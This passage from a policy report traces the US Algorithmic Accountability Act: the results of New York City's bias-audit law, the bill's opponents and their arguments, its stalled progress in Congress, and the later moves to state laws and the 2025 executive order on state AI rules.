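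The reply is that mandatory reporting is a first step. Schwartz and Brookman accepted a version of this, writing that internal assessments can catch problems earlier than would otherwise be possible, and that more documentation is "probably better than nothing at all." This modest claim seems right. A landlord that had to measure wrongful rejections might discover a gap it didn't know about, and a regulator could ask why it had left the gap in place. The risk is that Congress would require reporting and then do nothing more. Argument alone can't settle the disagreement, because a lot depends on how companies respond to such a law.

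### What happened in New York City

New York City has tried something close to what Consumer Reports wanted. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results on their websites. They must also notify applicants that they use these tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

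In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied how this was working a few months later. One author, Alan Smith, worked at Consumer Reports, which also emailed employers to check whether the team had missed anything. The study is therefore not independent evidence for Consumer Reports' views, but readers can inspect its method, and the researchers published their archive.

The team recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, along with the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The results are therefore more informative about professional jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could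 not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Consumer Reports' emails drew 26 replies and turned up two of the 18 audits. In 23 of the replies, the employer said the law did not apply to it.

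The study does not show that the 95% of employers for which it found no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use these tools, might still be looking for an auditor, might have hidden the report somewhere on its website, or might have decided that it is exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them be covered. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

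The published audits looked surprisingly good. They reported impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* (2024) suggests that lawyers may advise employers that ignoring the city's law is safer than obeying it, because a bad result could help someone sue. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's data cannot prove it.

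A good ratio can also hide a large difference in error rates. If a tenant score wrongly rejects 4% of reliable payers in one group and 9% in another, it accepts 96% and 91% of them, a ratio of about 0.95. Yet reliable payers in the second group are more than twice as likely to be rejected. The federal Act's broader requirement to evaluate differential performance could have revealed this difference, at least in the report to the FTC.

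New York's experience provides little evidence about whether self-assessment works, because the city required independent audits. It better illustrates the risks of letting companies decide whether a law covers them and relying on consumers to find the results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that laws meant to inform consumers can require a lot of effort from them, which they probably won't make. It also reported the researchers' proposals to define coverage by what a tool does, regardless of how much an employer relies on it, and to collect audits in a central database.

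The Act already had something like both. Its definitions were broad enough that an employer could not have escaped them by giving a score slightly less weight. Its repository would have been central, but without the audit results that the researchers wanted in theirs. The Act also covered suppliers, whereas New York regulates employers, which often lease their tools and cannot see how those tools work.

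Companies would still have an incentive to avoid finding or reporting bad results. A company that reported a large gap to the FTC would be giving evidence to an agency that can sue it, so it might prefer to claim that the test was infeasible. Keeping the results out of the repository might make companies somewhat more candid than they have been in New York, but it would also limit the public scrutiny that Consumer Reports wanted.

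The city requires independent auditors, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), its rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This supports Sampath's view that the government needs to set the standards.

Later evidence on enforcement is worse. A crowdsourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The fines were $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller found enforcement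 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. So at least some of the employers whose silence Wright and colleagues could not interpret were probably violating the law.

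The FTC would have had stronger powers than New York City, and it would have received an annual report from each company that complied. But with perhaps 50 to 75 additional people, it would still have had to find the companies that didn't report, across the country and many kinds of decisions. Schwartz and Brookman called the capacity for oversight and enforcement the most important thing for the government to fund, and New York's record supports their view.

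## Who opposed the bill, and why has it not become law?

Few organizations have publicly opposed the Act itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed the 2022 version by name, and a group of writers for a conservative legal society criticized it. Most of the other objections concern the 2019 version, different bills, or the regulation of algorithms in general. No version has reached a vote, even in committee. The versions introduced since 2022 have had no Republican sponsors, and in 2022 the House committee in charge focused on a privacy bill that covered some of the same ground.

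### The opponents on record

Just before a House hearing on the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wrote to the subcommittee to oppose H.R. 6580, the House version. It objected that the bill would require burdensome assessments of all automated decision systems, "rather than just high-risk applications", and predicted that many companies would have to wait for the FTC to approve low-risk software. It wanted Congress to pass a privacy law first, and to wait for the results of federal work on AI risk and of the Chamber's own AI commission. In comments to the NTIA the next year, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called for risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. It does not seem to have taken a public position on the 2023 or 2025 versions of the Act.

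BSA, a trade association for software companies, did not join the Chamber in opposing the bill, but it criticized the bill's details and never endorsed it. On the day the sponsors introduced the 2022 Act, BSA (2022) agreed with its "core proposition" that organizations should have to assess high-risk AI systems, but said the mechanics needed "fine tuning". BSA (2023) again called impact assessments the right overall approach, but doubted that the bill would be workable in practice. A few months later, BSA was asking Congress to require such assessments, according to Axios' *BSA The Software Alliance's 2024 plans* (2024), which names Microsoft and IBM among BSA's members.

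The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized the 2019 version. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, Joshua New would have preferred Congress to study the subject further, but he called the bill "salvageable" and proposed changes. The center's director, Daniel Castro (2022), made a related argument about a stricter Washington, D.C., bill in *Testimony on the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021*.

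Chilson et al. (2022) made the most sweeping criticism in *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations*. They described the 2022 Act as one of many proposals that together threatened to slow American innovation and let China pull ahead. They wrote the paper for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization that takes no position of its own on such matters.

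Some likely opponents said little or nothing about the Act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is a think tank that favors free markets. Its *House Subcommittee on Energy and Commerce Hosts Less than Festive Parade* lists the Act among the bills at the hearing but argues against only two others. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, does not seem to have commented on the Act. Its *Another Bill to Break Free Speech on Social Media Is Here* attacks a different bill, the similarly named Algorithm Accountability Act of November 2025, which would limit social media platforms' protection from lawsuits.

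### How good were the objections?

The Chamber was wrong about FTC approval, since a company would only have had to file a report before using a new system. Its complaint about low-risk systems is stronger. The bill covers only decisions with a significant effect on someone's life, but it does not rank those decisions by risk, so the same duties apply to software that approves mortgages and software that sets terms for a short-term rental. The FTC could adjust this somewhat, because the text Congress published in 2023 would require the agency to write guidelines on which systems a company should assess first and allow it to set different requirements for different kinds of decision.

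BSA wanted the bill to divide responsibility sensibly between the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. The bill does this in part. For example, the supplier of a tenant-screening score would assess the score, while a landlord using it would assess the whole screening procedure. But the bill gives both companies the same list of assessment steps, to be followed "as applicable", and leaves the FTC to decide which steps apply to which company. BSA's members sell software to other businesses, so they have an interest in how responsibility is divided.

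Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the Act would cost companies. Chilson et al. cited the European Commission's estimate that a quality management system, one requirement of the EU's AI Act, would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. If complying with the American bill cost the same, the set-up cost would be 2.4% to 4.1% of annual receipts for a tenant-score supplier that takes in $8 million a year, but only about 0.3% to 0.6% for a landlord that takes in $60 million. The two laws have different requirements, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cost would matter most to small suppliers.

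New made nearly the opposite complaint, that the 2019 bill exempted most companies even though small ones can do just as much harm. The sponsors partly addressed this when they added suppliers with as little as $5 million in receipts.

Both papers also warned that assessments are poorly suited to modern software, which companies may update weekly or even daily. The later versions of the bill treat assessment as ongoing, with one report a year, so a minor update would not normally require a new report. They do require an initial report for any "new" system but don't define the term, so the FTC would have to decide how much a company can change a tenant score before it counts as new.

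New also objects that the law should treat a harmful decision the same way whether a person or an algorithm makes it. A landlord who rejects applicants on instinct would have no duties under any version of the Act. The 2022 rewrite would have made companies evaluate the method that the software replaces, which at least brings human decisions into the comparison. Software also merits special attention because when many landlords buy the same score, one mistake can count against an applicant at many buildings, whereas a prejudiced landlord affects only their own tenants.

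Castro argued that lawmakers should reduce discrimination directly, by enforcing and strengthening civil rights law. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar argument about a Maryland bill, adding that rules only for AI ignore discrimination offline. Chilson et al. pointed to lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law as further remedies. These laws already apply to algorithms, but they are hard to use against discrimination victims cannot see. The Act would have produced evidence for enforcing them, so the two approaches are compatible.

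Trade secrets are a weak objection to this bill because it would let companies keep so much to themselves. New, a critic of the 2019 bill, thought it let them keep too much private. He wanted companies to publish their assessments with proprietary details removed, and expected that "trusted third parties such as Consumer Reports" would turn them into simple recommendations. His position on disclosure was closer to what Consumer Reports wanted than the bill's was. But he also wanted the assessments to be voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that did them well, including perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix a harmful system before the FTC could act.

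The objection to FTC power has more substance. The agency could add new kinds of critical decision, expand what the reports must contain, and define many of the bill's terms. Chilson et al. feared a "permission slip" system in which officials decide what software may go on the market. The sponsors replied, accurately, in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary* that the bill avoids "burdensome licensing regimes", new agencies and broad new categories of liability. Chilson et al. also made the bill sound stricter than it is. They wrote that it would require companies "to eliminate or mitigate" serious harms, but the 2023 text requires them only to "attempt to" do so, and the 2022 text appears to impose the same duty.

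Finally, the Act would leave state laws in place, so a company could face federal reporting duties on top of different rules in every state. NetChoice, opposing a Connecticut AI bill, said the likely result was an unnavigable patchwork that would be especially hard on small businesses. The federal bill addresses this only by directing the FTC to coordinate with state regulators and promote consistent treatment. Leaving states free to go further was an advantage for Consumer Reports, which was working on state bills.

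### The hearing of March 1, 2022

The 2022 Act seems to be the only version that received a hearing. The House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce considered it alongside four other bills. Jan Schakowsky and Frank Pallone, the Democratic leaders of the subcommittee and the full committee, spoke in favor of it. Mutale Nkonde of AI for the People, one of the bill's endorsers, told members that people who suffer discrimination by algorithms needed it to pass, and Laurel Lehman of Consumer Reports called for stronger regulation of algorithms.

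Republican leaders Gus Bilirakis and Cathy McMorris Rodgers were unenthusiastic. Bilirakis said the Democratic bills would reduce innovation, worsen consumers' experiences, and entrench the largest technology companies, according to The Wavelength's *Another Hearing On “Big Tech” But With Proposed Legislation*. He was criticizing three bills together, including one that would have banned surveillance advertising, so it's unclear how much of this he meant for the Act. McMorris Rodgers wanted the committee to examine AI in much greater depth before regulating it. She also objected that one of the bills would give the FTC sweeping new authority, and said Congress should first assess how the agency used the power it had. She may have meant another bill on the agenda, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute said would add 500 FTC employees.

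Hardly anyone at the hearing discussed the Act in detail. The Wavelength summarized questions from 23 members, and only three, all Democrats, asked about discriminatory or mistaken algorithmic decisions or about assessing algorithms. Clarke asked for examples of discrimination, Bobby Rush asked about errors in facial recognition, and Robin Kelly asked whether impact assessments would be more valuable than examining an algorithm. Republicans directed nearly all their questions to a Florida police official, mostly about crime and children's safety. The war in Ukraine had begun the week before, and S&P Global (2022) reported that members of both parties opened the hearing by condemning Russian disinformation.

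Both parties wanted a federal privacy law. Bilirakis urged Democrats to stop "beating around the bush" with separate bills and work on a single national privacy standard. Schakowsky replied that she looked forward to dealing with a comprehensive privacy bill very soon.

### Four Congresses

| Congress | Bills | House majority | Senate majority | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | H.R. 2231, S. 1108 | Democratic | Republican | Sent to committee |
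| 2021–2022 | H.R. 6580, S. 3572 | Democratic | Democratic | House subcommittee hearing |
| 2023–2024 | H.R. 5628, S. 2892 | Republican | Democratic | Sent to committee |
| 2025–2026 | H.R. 5511, S. 2164 | Republican | Republican | Sent to committee |

The 2022 House bill had 40 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan. The Senate bill's sponsors were also all Democrats; Biometric Update's *US Congress takes another run at AI accountability* names six besides Wyden and Booker. Both bills expired in January 2023.

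Republicans had won the House by the time the sponsors reintroduced the bill in September 2023. The Senate bill had 12 Democratic sponsors, according to the U.S. Congress record. The House sent its version to the subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce. Bilirakis now chaired that subcommittee, and BSA's chief executive testified there on AI the next month (Espinel, 2023). Neither bill got any further, and both expired in January 2025.

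The 2025 Senate bill has eight sponsors. Only two of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has to consider it first, had co-sponsored it by mid-2026, according to an unofficial congressional tracker. Eleven of the committee's 13 Democrats had not. The House bill grew from 22 sponsors to 31, but in late August 2026 Congress's records showed no action beyond its referral to committee on the day Clarke introduced it. The Senate bill was in the same position in early September. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

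The two 2025 bills are no longer identical. The Senate version keeps the earlier terms and the same eleven section headings, ending with "No preemption". Clarke's version requires assessments of "certain algorithms". According to CongressDocket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an unofficial summary, Clarke's version replaces the automated decision system with a "covered algorithm", meaning a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques for tasks such as making decisions, helping people make them, or ranking information.

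This definition is narrower in one way. The 2022 and 2023 Acts covered any computation that served as a basis for a decision, so they would have included a simple formula that adds points for a tenant's income and subtracts some for late payments. Such a formula might not count as a "similar technique" in the new House text, even if it made the same mistakes as a more advanced score. But the mention of ranking information could extend the definition to software that sorts applicants without recommending any. The size thresholds, annual reports, repository and new FTC staff seem to remain.

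### Why it failed

Most bills fail, so the Act's failure may not need much explanation. Chilson et al. quote a Stanford University report which found that only 2% of proposed AI bills became law in the years up to 2021.

The lack of Republican support is the best-documented obstacle. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats had 50 seats in 2022, so the Act would have needed at least ten Republicans. No Republican senator sponsored it. From 2023 Republicans controlled the House and could also stop the bill there by not scheduling it.

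But Democrats could have brought the bill to a House committee vote in 2022 without any Republican help. It stalled probably because the committee preferred a bill with a chance of passing. In June, Pallone introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act with Schakowsky, McMorris Rodgers and Bilirakis. The four had divided over the Algorithmic Accountability Act in March. The committee approved the new bill in July by 53 to 2. It would have required companies to evaluate the design of certain algorithms before using them, and large holders of data to assess the effects of their algorithms every year.

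The privacy bill would also have overridden many state privacy laws, a benefit to companies that the Act did not offer. That helped win over Republicans but alarmed California, which had a strong law of its own, and the House never voted on the bill. The committee's leaders are documented as having united behind the privacy bill, but none seems to have explained why they left the Act behind, so it is a reasonable inference, not a documented fact, that the privacy bill displaced it.

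There is less evidence that industry stopped the bill. The Chamber, a powerful lobby, opposed it in a letter, and McMorris Rodgers made similar arguments for studying AI first and passing a privacy law. But she may have held those views anyway, and BSA's position shows that large software companies could accept mandatory assessments in some form. Private lobbying could have mattered more than these public statements, but they are not evidence of it.

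The Act has since gained a more ambitious rival. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) includes evaluations before a system goes into use, impact assessments afterward, and a section on discrimination. Its Senate counterpart, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), also uses the term "covered algorithm", so Clarke's new wording may be an effort to align the bills. Supporters who want to ban discriminatory algorithms outright now have a reason to focus on that bill, but it came too late to be a reason the Act failed in 2022.

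### The fight moves to the states

With Congress stuck, Consumer Reports put more of its effort into state laws. It backed Colorado's SB 205, which the governor signed in May 2024, while asking legislators to amend it. As passed, the law required companies that use high-risk AI for important decisions to carry out impact assessments, much like the Act. It went further than the Act by also requiring them to tell people about the system, explain unfavorable decisions such as rejected rental applications, and offer a chance to appeal. The Act would only have required companies to evaluate these measures.

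In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to the end of June 2026, which gave it another session to revise the text. Adam Thierer, in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, described lawmakers as "scrambling to fix their own mistakes". Thierer has long opposed such rules, but the governor had also asked for changes when signing the Colorado bill.

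In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most regulation of AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", as The Guardian reported in *Republicans propose prohibiting US states from regulating AI for 10 years* (2025). Consumer Reports opposed the ban. Because there was no federal law, the ban would have left many automated decisions without rules written for them, although general laws against discrimination would still have applied. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

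President Trump returned to the issue in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which criticized Colorado's law and set up a group at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. NetChoice welcomed the order, saying startups cannot cope with 50 sets of rules. The order also told the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, including when the ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. The Act would have equipped the FTC to investigate automated decisions, but the order directed the agency to help limit how states regulate them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a policy statement does not bind the courts.
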